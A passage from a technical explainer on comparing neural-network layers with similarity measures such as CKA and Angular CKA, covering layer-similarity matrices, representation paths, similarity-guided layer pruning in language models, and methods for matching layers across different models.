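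A stricter test for two checkpoints of one model is to train the probe on one and apply it unchanged to the other. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations with an assistant, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Fine-tuning had therefore left the directions that the lens reads almost intact, though it may have changed others. The same transfer would normally fail between separately trained models, because their residual streams share no axes.

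## Similarity between the layers of one network

A probe curve tracks one property that the analyst chose in advance. To find where the representation as a whole changes, the analyst can compare every pair of layers in a network. The scores form a layer similarity matrix like the A–A block in the first section.

### Building and reading the matrix

The analyst computes a similarity score, usually CKA, for every pair of layers from their activation matrices. CKA doesn't depend on the order of the two layers, so a network with L layers requires L(L − 1)/2 scores, or 2,145 for 66 layers. Plotting the scores as colours on a grid, with the layers in order along both edges, makes the patterns visible.

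Neighbouring layers usually resemble each other, so the highest scores tend to form a band along the diagonal. The band is narrow where the representation changes quickly and wide where it changes slowly.

Residual networks often show a checkerboard as well. In a ResNet-62, Kornblith and colleagues found that activations recorded after a residual addition resembled other such activations, while activations from inside the blocks did not. A small invented network, R, shows how this arises. It receives the same four inputs as the earlier toy networks and has to predict the same label c. Its residual stream has three coordinates and starts as (3a, b, 0). Block 1 adds (0, b, 0). Block 2 works out the label from the signs of the first two coordinates and adds (0, 0, c/2). The output depends only on the third coordinate. Linear CKA gives:

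| | Stream 0 | Block 1 | Stream 1 | Block 2 | Stream 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stream 0** | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| **Block 1** | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| **Stream 1** | 0.95 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| **Block 2** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| **Stream 2** | 0.95 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The three stream rows alternate between high and low scores because the stream carries 3a past both blocks, while the blocks' outputs don't contain it. The checkerboard therefore reflects where the analyst recorded the activations. Plotting the stream and the block interiors in separate matrices, as Kornblith and colleagues did for their ResNet, removes the checkerboard. They also found a checkerboard when they compared separately trained translation transformers. Attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers more than they resembled feed-forward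 ones.

An abrupt boundary in the matrix means that the layers on one side resemble each other but not the layers on the other side. The architecture explains some boundaries. In the ResNet-62, layers that work on grids of the same size were more alike than layers that work on grids of different sizes. Other boundaries have no such obvious cause. In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained a 12-layer vision transformer and measured CKA between neighbouring layers on 1,000 photographs. CKA was lowest between layers 4 and 5, where SVCCA also dropped, and was consistently high from layer 6 to layer 12. This was a single small model, so the boundary may be elsewhere in other models.

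A large square of high scores is a stronger pattern than a wide band because it requires high scores even between layers that are far apart within the square. Nguyen and colleagues found such squares in very wide and very deep image networks, as a later section describes. A few large components or outlier inputs can produce a square on their own, as the section on similarity scores explained, so a square doesn't show that its layers do nothing. Neighbouring layers can also have high similarity scores while other properties of the representation change. In Kapil and Upla's transformer, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 8 and had fallen substantially by layer 12, although neighbouring layers were similar throughout that range.

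### When extra layers add little

Kornblith and colleagues backed up a similarity matrix with a second measurement. They started from a 10-layer image network without residual connections and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10, and the mean accuracies were:

| Layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93.9% |
| 18 | 94.8% |
| 34 | 93.7% |
| 66 | 91.3% |

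Doubling the depth helped, but adding more layers after that made the network worse. In the matrix of the 66-layer network, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. The group then trained a linear probe on every layer to name the object. In the shallower networks, probes on later layers did steadily better. In the 66-layer network, this improvement stopped less than halfway through the layers.

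The two results support each other because the methods have different weaknesses. CKA can miss a small component that carries the class, which a probe can read. A probe tests only the property it was trained on, while CKA responds to any large change in how the layer arranges the inputs. Together they are good evidence that the later layers did little to refine the representation for this task. These layers also did harm, since the network ended up 3.5 points less accurate than the 18-layer one. He et al. had seen the same problem in their plain networks and introduced residual connections to solve it. When Kornblith et al. applied CKA to ResNets, they found no comparable run of redundant layers.

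### Turning similarity into distance

It would be useful to compare the sum of the changes along a network with the overall change from start to finish, but 1 − CKA doesn't allow this because it isn't a true distance. In toy network A, 1 − CKA is 0.184 for the first step and 0.423 for the second, a total of 0.606. But the first and last layers have a CKA of 0, so the direct difference between them is 1. A true distance between two layers can't be larger than the sum of the distances through a third layer.

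Angular CKA, which Williams and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this problem:

θ(X, Y) = arccos(CKA(X, Y))

CKA uses a table of dot products for each layer. Once centered and scaled to length 1, each table is a point on a sphere in a space with one dimension per table entry. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two such points, so its arccosine is the distance between them along the sphere's surface. The distance is 0° for two layers that differ only by a rotation, a shift or a uniform scaling, and 90° for layers with a CKA of 0. It is the same in both directions, and it is never greater than the total distance through a third layer.

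Expressing CKA as an angle also makes high scores between neighbouring layers easier to judge. A CKA of 0.95 corresponds to 18.2°. Five such steps in the same direction add up to more than 90°, so a network can completely replace its representation within five layers even if all neighbouring layers score 0.95.

### The shortest route to the labels

Lange and colleagues treat a network as a path from the raw pixels towards the labels, and they used Angular CKA to compare this path with the shortest possible one. They placed the labels on the sphere by treating them as a representation with one column per class, containing 1 for inputs of that class and 0 for all others.

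The shortest route between two points on a sphere is an arc. If K₀ and K₁ are the scaled tables for the pixels and the labels, and Ω is the angle between them, the points on the arc are

K(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) K₀ + sin(tΩ) K₁] / sin Ω

where t runs from 0 to 1. Every point on the shortest route is therefore a mixture of the two tables, in which the arrangement of the pixels fades out as the arrangement of the labels fades in.

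The group described a path by the following quantities:

- **Projected progress.** Find the point on the shortest route closest to a layer, and measure how far along the route it lies.
- **Progress and deviation of a step.** Split the step from one layer to the next into a part that heads from the current layer straight towards the labels and a part at right angles to that direction.
- **Interior angle.** At each layer, measure the angle between the direction back to the previous layer and the direction on to the next. A path that continues straight ahead has an angle of 180°, and a right-angle turn has one of 90°.

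The two earlier toy networks illustrate these quantities. In each, the first layer stands in for the pixels, and the last layer matches the labels exactly. These two layers are 90° apart, so no path between them can be shorter than 90°. The totals below are sums of unrounded steps.

| | First step | Second step | Total | Hidden layer's distance from the shortest route | Interior angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
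| **Network A** | 35.3° | 54.7° | 90.0° | 0° | 180° |
| **Network B** | 80.1° | 14.0° | 94.2° | 9.9° | 134° |

Network A takes the shortest possible path. Its hidden layer keeps a and b at equal strength and adds c, so its table is a mixture of the first layer's table and the label's. Network B's hidden layer keeps a but drops b, which no mixture of the two tables does. It is therefore 9.9° off the shortest path, although it is much closer to the labels than A's hidden layer is. Both networks solve the task perfectly, so a shorter path is not necessarily better.

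### The paths that image networks take

In 2022, Lange and colleagues traced the path of representations through a ResNet-14 trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images and counting each residual block as one step. Nearly all the path's interior angles were close to 90°, although the researchers had expected training to straighten it. Each block changed the representation in a direction almost unrelated to the previous change, and only the later blocks moved it towards the labels.

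They then saved another ResNet-14 every ten batches during its first pass through the training data. Before training, its layers moved away from the pixels but came no closer to the labels, and projected progress was zero at every layer. Progress appeared after a few training steps. The interior angles started slightly above 90° and moved closer to it. Random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always at right angles, but this doesn't explain why the path was straighter before training than after.

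In ResNets of different sizes and VGG networks, progress per block was about 0.1 radian (5.7°) and deviation was about 0.3 radian (17°). On a flat surface, a step with these proportions would point about 72° away from the labels. Deeper networks made less progress and deviated less per block. At a given depth, wider networks deviated less. When plotted against relative depth, the curves for ResNets of different widths and depths nearly coincided, so these networks spread the same changes fairly evenly over their layers, however many there were. In VGG networks, progress depended more on the absolute number of layers passed.

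*Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with five training runs per architecture and a less biased estimate of CKA. The usual debiased formula doesn't place each layer at a point on a sphere, so it can't provide angles or shortest routes. The new estimate does place each layer on a sphere, and it uses only the entries below the diagonal of each centered table. This leaves out each input's dot product with itself, the main source of the bias. The turns of about 90° remained, and training made them sharper in wide, shallow networks.

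This version also measured how training changed the length of the steps. Blocks generally changed the representation more after training than before, especially in shallow networks. In very deep networks, most steps were small, but a few were about as long as the longest steps in shallower networks. Kapil and Upla likewise found that average CKA between layers fell during training. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control. If neighbouring layers are as similar after training as before, the architecture may account for most of the similarity.

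The 2023 paper also placed the paths of several networks on one map. All the networks trained on CIFAR-10 took nearly the same path. When given CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on TinyImageNet, another set of photographs, started along the same path and then branched off. The map shows only the two main directions of variation, so paths that coincide on it may differ in other directions.

It is unclear why the networks take such indirect paths. Lange and colleagues suggest that the paths might look shorter under a different distance measure, that the networks may be inefficient, or that a single block may be unable to move straight towards the labels. The last explanation must be at least partly right, because a table for 1,000 inputs has about 500,000 independent entries, and a block generally has fewer weights than that. It also fits the finding that wider networks deviate less.

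Angular CKA, the distance on the sphere, doesn't measure how hard it is to compute one layer's representation from another's. It is the same in both directions, but a function can be much easier to compute than its inverse. A layer that deviates from the shortest path may compute something a later layer needs, so the deviation isn't necessarily wasted.

### Choosing layers to remove from language models

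Distances between layers also have a practical use. If a run of layers hardly changes the representation, an engineer might be able to delete it and get a smaller, faster model. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested this on seven language models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the number of layers to remove, n.
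2. For every layer ℓ, measure the distance between the input to layer ℓ and the input to layer ℓ + n, averaged over many texts.
3. Find the ℓ with the smallest distance, delete the n layers that start there and connect the two ends.
4. Optionally, fine-tune the shortened model briefly to repair the mismatch, which the group calls healing.

The distance for one text is

d = (1/π) arccos( x_ℓ · x_{ℓ+n} / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_{ℓ+n}‖) )

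where x_ℓ is the residual stream at the last token, the only position whose state depends on the whole text. Unlike Angular CKA, this formula compares the two activation vectors of a single input directly. That works because every layer writes to the same residual stream, so the coordinates correspond.

The method relies on the residual stream being a running sum of the layers' updates. If a layer's update is small, removing that layer leaves the next layer's input almost the same. Removing an early layer should do more damage than removing a later one, because more layers then receive a changed input.

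The distances were generally smallest between deep layers, while runs that included the last layer had the largest or nearly the largest distances. The researchers removed more and more layers and tested each shortened model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy stayed roughly level and then fell abruptly to chance. The point of collapse varied between model families:

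| Model | Share of layers removed at the collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45% to 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

Removing layers harmed the models even before the collapse. Their error at predicting the next token rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, even after healing. Llama 2 70B also lost accuracy straight away on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). On a version of MMLU that required the model to write out its reasoning, accuracy also stayed level over a range of layers removed, so writing out its reasoning didn't make the model more fragile. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers play a large part in storing knowledge, while the deeper ones matter for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

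Another method removed the deepest layers except the last, without measuring any distances. Before healing, this did much more damage than removing layers chosen by similarity. After healing, the two methods gave almost the same results. Similarity therefore helps to choose layers whose removal does less immediate damage, but good results after healing are weak evidence that the deleted layers did nothing.

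### Why a similar neighbour can still matter

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested whether layers that barely change their input are unimportant. They removed the middle layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo one at a time and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They then compared this change with 1 minus the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. If that measure predicted importance well, removing layers with higher values would reduce accuracy more, and the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo.

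These figures leave out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognize as important, so correlations over the whole network might be stronger. The measure still fails badly for some middle layers. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the direction of the residual stream, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average.

Layers look alike partly because the residual stream carries forward everything that earlier layers added to it. If the stream has length 10 and a layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is 0.995, whatever the update contains. The same update would turn a stream of length 5 by 11° but one of length 20 by only 3°. Schulte and Rügamer found that activations grew longer with depth in the three language models they examined, which may partly explain why deep layers look so alike.

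A small update can still decide the output if later layers depend on it. In network R, streams 1 and 2 have a CKA of 0.9997, which rounds to 1.00 in the matrix. Gromov and colleagues' formula gives a change of 0.085 for block 1 and 0.044 for block 2, so their method would remove block 2. But only block 2 computes the label. Without it, the third coordinate is zero for every input and the network does no better than chance. Removing block 1 would do no harm, because block 2 needs only the signs of a and b.

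Hinostroza and colleagues prove that transformers can fail in the same way. For any dataset without repeated inputs and any small value ε, they construct a transformer that answers every question correctly but gets every answer wrong when one particular layer is removed. That layer has a cosine score of ε, the lowest of any layer. The construction needs later layers that amplify a small change, and some coordinates that don't affect the answer, so that other layers can alter the stream a great deal without doing anything useful. The result for OLMo's layer 16 suggests that trained models can contain similar layers.

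The group recommends measuring a layer's importance by the accuracy lost when it is removed:

relevance = 1 − max(accuracy without the layer − chance, 0) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

Suppose a model scores 75% on a test where guessing scores 25%. If removing a layer lowers accuracy to 50%, that layer's relevance is 1 − (50 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 0.5. A negative value means the model does better without the layer. The formula applies only if the full model does better than chance.

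A layer's importance, measured by the accuracy lost when it is removed, depends on the task. Removing block 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but by only about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Ranking the layers by cosine similarity had given nearly the same order for every dataset.

The choice of measure also affects conclusions about reasoning. When the group removed layers from Llama 3 8B by cosine similarity, HellaSwag accuracy fell early, as Gromov and colleagues had found for Llama 2. When they instead chose layers by how much accuracy fell without them, accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed. The model therefore doesn't need every layer for HellaSwag, but similarity alone couldn't identify the unnecessary ones.

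For a broader test, they removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B without healing and averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| How the layers were chosen | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 70.0% |
| Lost accuracy, separately for each benchmark | 67.5% |
| Cosine similarity, separately for each benchmark | 59.5% |
| Lost accuracy, one choice for all eight | 65.0% |
| Cosine similarity, one choice for all eight | 60.1% |
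| Lost accuracy on a general web-text dataset | 50.2% |

Choosing layers by the accuracy lost without them worked well when the data used to choose them resembled the benchmarks, but worse than cosine similarity when the data came only from general web text. It also took longer, an average of 4.6 hours compared with about 9 minutes, because it requires testing the model again without each layer.

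With a quarter of the layers removed, fine-tuning ("healing") the model eliminated most of these differences, and even choosing layers at random came close to the other methods. With half removed, the healed models scored 42.2 when layers were chosen by lost accuracy, 31.2 when chosen by cosine similarity and 20.5 when chosen at random, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Removing one layer can also change how important another is, so the group measured every remaining layer again after each removal. Even then, removing the least important layer each time may not find the best set of layers to remove together.

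## Matching the layers of two networks

When a layer similarity matrix covers two networks, it isn't obvious which row corresponds to which column. A 32-layer language model has no layer 60 to compare with layer 60 of an 80-layer model. The analyst therefore has to choose which layers to compare before reporting how similar the two networks are.

### Four ways to pair layers

The matrix in the first section compares an invented two-layer network A to a four-layer network B. The table applies four common pairing rules to that matrix, with the similarity scores in brackets.

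| Rule | Partner of A1 | Partner of A2 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same index | B1 (0.89) | B2 (0.69) | Both networks do the same work at the same layer number |
| Same relative depth | B2 (0.89) | B4 (0.90) | Both networks spread their work over depth in the same proportions |
| Best-scoring partner | B1 or B2 (0.89) | B4 (0.90) | The score can tell layers apart |
| Joint assignment | B1 and B2 | B3 and B4 | Every layer has a counterpart |

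Pairing layers by index makes sense for two training runs of the same architecture. Here it pairs A2 with B2, although A2 is much more similar to B4.

Choosing the best-scoring partner requires no assumption about depth, but it can fail when one layer resembles everything. Suppose networks C and D have three layers each, with these scores:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
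| **C2** | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **C3** | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

D2 is the best match for all three layers of C, but the best matches for D1, D2 and D3 are C1, C2 and C3 respectively, so the result depends on the direction of the comparison. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, point out that very wide layers can match many others, as D2 does here, because their many units overlap partly with many different representations. A joint one-to-one assignment avoids these repeated matches by choosing all the pairs together. Of the six possible assignments for these layers, pairing them in order has the highest total score, 2.10, and the next best has 1.95. Picking the highest of many scores also inflates the reported similarity, as a later section explains.

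### A shared sequence in 24 language models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open-weight language models from five developers. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. They ran 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, through each model and saved the last token's activations at the end of every layer. For every pair of layers from two models, they computed the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, using each text's 10 nearest neighbours by direction.

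One of the texts announces a training series for ice climbers. Its nearest neighbours depend strongly on the layer:

| Layers compared | Neighbours in common |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B layer 10 and Gemma-2-9B layer 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B layer 30 and Gemma-2-9B layer 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B layers 10 and 30 | 0 of 10 |

Many of the neighbours that the two models share in the first row end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, although their subjects seem unrelated. They include a quiz about a baking show and a report on a Swedish prosecutor. The invitation may dominate the activations at this depth. Wolfram and Schein found no such common feature among the neighbours in the later layers.

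Across the whole sample of texts, the high scores ran diagonally through the matrix, from the first layers of both models to the last. A layer usually scored highest with a layer at a roughly similar relative depth. In the example, layer 10 of Llama is at a relative depth of 0.31 and layer 20 of Gemma is at 0.48.

The match was looser still between Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32. Their early layers corresponded almost one to one, but many of the larger model's middle layers corresponded to only a few in the smaller one. The last layers were all fairly similar, which blurred the diagonal. Wolfram and Schein say that the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one to one. If layer 15 matches layer 15 in this pair, the relative depths are 0.19 and 0.47, so relative depth would be a poor way to match the early layers of models this different in size. They suggest that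 every model has to parse its input, while the middle layers may do more optional work that a small model can compress. They did not test this explanation.

The best matches were about as similar in the middle of the models as at either end. Earlier studies had found more agreement in early layers. *SVCCA* reported this for a plain convolutional network and a ResNet, and John Wu and colleagues reported it in 2020 for an older generation of language models.

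### Why each finding needs the other

Wolfram and Schein's argument combines two findings that would mean little separately. The sequential finding is that a text's neighbours change with depth, and the comparative finding is that two models agree at corresponding depths.

Together, the sequential and comparative findings suggest that the two models pass through a similar sequence of arrangements. A single obvious grouping, such as by text length, can't explain the agreement between them, because it would make the overlap high in every cell of the matrix. Instead, layers 10 and 30 of Llama share no neighbours, and each agrees with a different layer of Gemma. Because the models were trained separately, their agreement also rules out the possibility that neighbours change with depth in a way that is arbitrary and different for each model.

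The amount of agreement is weaker evidence than its pattern. Unrelated layers would have an overlap of only about 0.005 here, and even 0.02 would be extraordinarily unlikely. But that is a very low bar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found that untrained copies agreed more than trained ones:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CKA between models | 0.864 | 0.612 |
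| Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

High agreement can therefore come from the architecture and the inputs, without any learning. This explains the diagonal only if untrained models also have one. *Logic Before Language* (2026) offers indirect evidence that they would not have a strong one. Early in training, many pairs of layers within its language models had similar representations. Later, distant layers became less similar and clearer blocks appeared in the matrix. Much of the difference between layers thus seems to develop during training.

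### Testing for a diagonal

To check that the diagonal was not a coincidence, Wolfram and Schein compared the average overlap inside a diagonal band with the average outside it. If i numbers the layers of the deeper model, which has n layers, and j those of the shallower one, which has m, the band contains the cells with

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

For two models of equal depth, this is the ordinary diagonal. The average was higher inside the band than outside it for every pair of models. A t-test gave p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but it assumes that the cells are independent, which they aren't, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and cells in the same row share a layer.

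The researchers therefore used a block bootstrap. They cut each matrix into overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells, drew blocks at random and assembled them into a scrambled matrix. This preserves the resemblance between neighbouring cells but destroys any pattern across the whole matrix. They made 100,000 scrambled versions of each matrix and counted how often the difference between inside and outside was at least as large as in the real matrix. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.0048, or 0.015 with 10 × 10 blocks, so the difference is statistically significant for every pair at the usual threshold of 0.05.

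The test is less informative for models of very different depths because the band is wider. It covers 26% of the matrix for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 61% for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B. For the second pair, a significant result mainly shows that early layers don't match late ones. The evidence for a correspondence in relative depth comes from the positions of the best-scoring partners, which this test doesn't measure.

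### Inputs that weaken the pattern

The diagonal remained when Wolfram and Schein compared only the single nearest neighbour, and it was generally present for film reviews too. Other inputs weakened or removed it:

| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| English book passages for one model, German translations for the other | Lower overlap and a weak diagonal |
| Instructions, given to Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version | Much lower overlap in the later layers |
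| Random strings of 100 characters | High overlap between many layers, but no diagonal |

In the early and late layers, random strings were neighbours if they had the same last few characters, such as "Uc". This single obvious feature made the early layers of one model agree with both the early and the late layers of another. The middle layers did not group strings this way, and they differed between models.

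The results on instruction prompts show that the choice of inputs can hide an effect of fine-tuning. On web text, the two versions of Gemma had a strong diagonal at all depths, so an analyst who used only those inputs would have concluded that instruction tuning changed little. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the later layers perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, but they also mention the simpler possibility that the developers trained only those layers.

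### Scores that can find the right layer

Matching each layer to its best-scoring partner worked for Wolfram and Schein, but it doesn't work with every score. When Shah and Khosla matched the layers of language models by RSA or linear regression, early layers did not consistently match early layers. The studies also used different models, texts and ways of reducing a text to one row, so the score may not be the only reason their results differ.

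Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test is a clearer check because it uses copies of one architecture. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) ran it on five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

| Score | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 16% | 7% |
| SVCCA | 50% | 44% |
| Linear CKA | 69% | 61% |
| Relative representations | 87% | 78% |
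| ITDA | 88% | 89% |

Relative representations describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference inputs. ITDA also uses reference inputs, but it selects them separately for each layer:

1. Start with a small dictionary of stored activations from the layer.
2. Approximate each new activation as a weighted sum of a few stored ones.
3. If the error is above a threshold, add the new activation to the dictionary and label it with its prompt and token.
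4. Compare two layers by the Jaccard similarity of their dictionaries' labels.

The score compares the labels, which refer to inputs, so it doesn't need a map between the two networks' units. It is high when the same inputs were hard to describe using earlier inputs in both layers. Pooling the dictionaries from all layers also gives a score for whole models. This score was 0.56 to 0.59 for two models with the same GPT-2 architecture, and 0.46 to 0.47 for a small GPT-2 and a medium one.

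### Assigning all layers at once

Shah and Khosla's method, multi-level optimal transport, makes a joint assignment even when the networks have different depths. It twice applies optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from several sources to several destinations at the lowest total cost.

At the inner level, it matches units. For layer ℓ of one network and layer m of the other, the cost of matching unit i with unit j is 1 minus the correlation of their activations over the inputs. The cheapest matching in which every unit takes an equal share gives the cost C_ℓm of pairing the two layers. At the outer level, the method matches the layers. If the networks have L and M layers, it finds the non-negative weights P_ℓm that minimize

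Σ_ℓ Σ_m P_ℓm C_ℓm, with Σ_m P_ℓm = 1/L and Σ_ℓ P_ℓm = 1/M

The two constraints give all layers within a network equal weight. In the example above, A1 and A2 each have a weight of 1/2, and each layer of B receives 1/4. If the cost is 1 minus the score, the lowest-cost plan divides A1's weight between B1 and B2, and A2's between B3 and B4. When two networks have the same number of layers, at least one optimal plan pairs their layers one to one.

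Shah and Khosla applied this to Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 2,552 prompts. The resulting plans were roughly diagonal, and a single layer of a shallow model often matched several consecutive layers of a deeper one. To measure each plan's quality, they used it to predict one model's activations from the other's on held-out prompts, then averaged the correlation between predicted and actual values. As a control, they shuffled which layers the plan paired but still used the best matching of units for each new pair.

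| Models | Joint assignment | Shuffled layers | Best-scoring partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B, Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B, Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

The joint assignment was best in every row, but it beat the shuffled layers by only 0.009 to 0.048. The shuffled layers also beat the best-scoring partner for four of the six pairs. Much of the method's advantage may therefore come from averaging several layers, which tends to improve predictions even when the layers don't correspond.

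The diagonal is also less surprising than it looks. Although the constraints don't force early layers to match early layers, only one plan satisfies them if the layers match in order, and it pairs layers by relative depth. The method therefore can't reproduce the one-to-one match that Wolfram and Schein saw between the early layers of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, because each of Mistral's 32 layers must receive the weight of 2.5 of Llama's 80. The constraints are also unsuitable for a network with many redundant layers, since each of those must receive a full share.

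Shah and Khosla tested the joint assignment on brain recordings, where the correct matches are known. They treated seven visual regions in each of four people as layers, and the joint assignment matched each region to the same region in another person's brain. Pairing each region with its best-scoring partner did not recover all of these matches, although it predicted the activity about equally well.

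Results on vision transformers were mixed, probably because the method matches individual units and the residual stream has no preferred axes. For one pair of models, the joint assignment scored 0.149 and the best-scoring partner 0.417. When both approaches could also rotate each layer, the joint assignment scored 0.788 and the best partner 0.571, and the joint assignment scored higher for all ten pairs. The same concern applies to language models, but the version with rotations required too much computation for them. Even without rotations, the computation grows with the square of the number of layers and slightly faster than the cube of their width.

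### One comparison for the whole network

*From Layers to Networks* avoids pairing layers by merging several layers of each network into one table before comparing them. It starts from linear CKA's table of dot products between inputs, in its centered form K̄, and turns it into

P = U + αK̄

where every entry of U is 1/m for m inputs, and α is small enough that no entry of P is negative. Each row of P then sums to 1, so its entries can serve as the probabilities of stepping from one input to another in a random walk. Similar inputs have higher probabilities. Multiplying the tables of several layers describes a walk that takes one step according to each layer. Because the rows and columns of K̄ sum to zero, the product for two layers simplifies to

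P₂P₁ = U + α₂α₁K̄₂K̄₁

The method then applies the CKA formula to the products from the two networks. If it uses only one layer from each network, the result is ordinary CKA.

Under this formula, merging keeps only the structure that all the chosen layers share. In toy network A from the section on similarity scores, the first layer holds columns a and b, and the hidden layer holds a, b and c, so their product keeps a and b. In network B, the hidden layer holds a and 2c, so the product keeps only a. The score between the two networks is 0.71. If we add the last layer, which holds only c, both products are zero and the score is undefined.

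The method's theory treats layers as separate noisy views of the same content and requires their noise to be independent. The paper calls this an idealization, because each layer is computed from the one before. Also, as a product gets longer, it approaches U and rounding errors eventually exceed the remaining signal, so the paper merges at most eight layers.

The table shows how well the merged score and ordinary CKA track differences in behaviour between networks. The first five rows come from Klabunde and colleagues' ReSi benchmark, and the last comes from Ding and colleagues' hardest test.

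| Behaviour and model | CKA on one layer | CKA on merged layers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, BERT | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Individual predictions, BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Individual predictions, SmolLM2 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, ResNet18 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy on antonyms, BERT | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Merging layers helped most with language models, but the choice of layers depended on the test. For BERT on ReSi, the paper used five layers spread over the network to track accuracy, and only the last two to track individual predictions, while ordinary CKA always used the last hidden layer. Each ReSi correlation also rests on only 45 pairs of networks, so the gains may be smaller on a new test.

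### An earlier checkpoint as the second network

The matrix can also compare a network with an earlier checkpoint of itself. The layers then correspond by index, so the diagonal shows how closely each layer at that checkpoint resembles its final form.

In 2017, *SVCCA* used such matrices to follow a convolutional network and a ResNet as they trained on CIFAR-10. The layers nearest the input approached their final representations first and later layers followed, except for the very top ones. This suggested a way to save computation called Freeze Training, which stops updating each layer after a fraction of the training time equal to the layer's relative depth, so layer 3 of 10 stops after 30%. Averaged over ten runs, networks trained this way did at least as well on new images as normally trained ones. This suggests that the early layers' later changes were unnecessary, but it doesn't prove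 that those layers had stopped changing, because the later layers could adapt to the frozen ones.

The measurement relies on the SVCCA score, which did little better than chance when Kornblith and colleagues used it to match the layers of image networks. Early layers may also look settled because they are close to the input. A first layer can preserve much of the arrangement of the raw images whether its weights are random or trained, so the untrained layer may already resemble the trained one. Comparing each layer's score with its score at initialization would separate this effect from learning.

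Later work on language models supports only part of the 2017 result. Leask and colleagues repeated the analysis with ITDA and found that only the first two layers settled before the end of training. They cite *Tending Towards Stability* (Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) as another study in which early layers settled first. That study used CKA to follow the layers of Pythia models of several sizes.

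Checkpoints from two training runs also need to be matched, because the runs may reach the same stage at different times. Shah and Khosla added a third level to their method that matches checkpoints, in addition to layers and units. They tested it on 154 checkpoints from each of two runs of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, that differed only in their random seed. The joint assignment matched early checkpoints with early ones and late with late. Choosing the best match for each checkpoint separately produced no clear order.

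## What changes when the architecture changes

Matching layers shows how similar two networks are, but not why they differ. If a wide network and a deep one have a CKA of 0.6, the difference in shape may be the reason, but two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, might score no higher. Isolating the effect of an architecture change requires a controlled experiment and both kinds of analysis. Sequential analysis shows how changes in the representation are distributed across each network's layers, and comparative analysis shows whether the architectures learn the same representations.

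### Designing the comparison

A controlled comparison has five steps:

1. Choose one factor to vary, such as depth, and keep the training data and training procedure the same.
2. Train several copies of each architecture from different random initializations.
3. Run the same inputs through every network.
4. Compute similarity scores between networks with the same architecture. Their average is the seed baseline.
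5. Compute the scores between architectures and compare them with the baseline.

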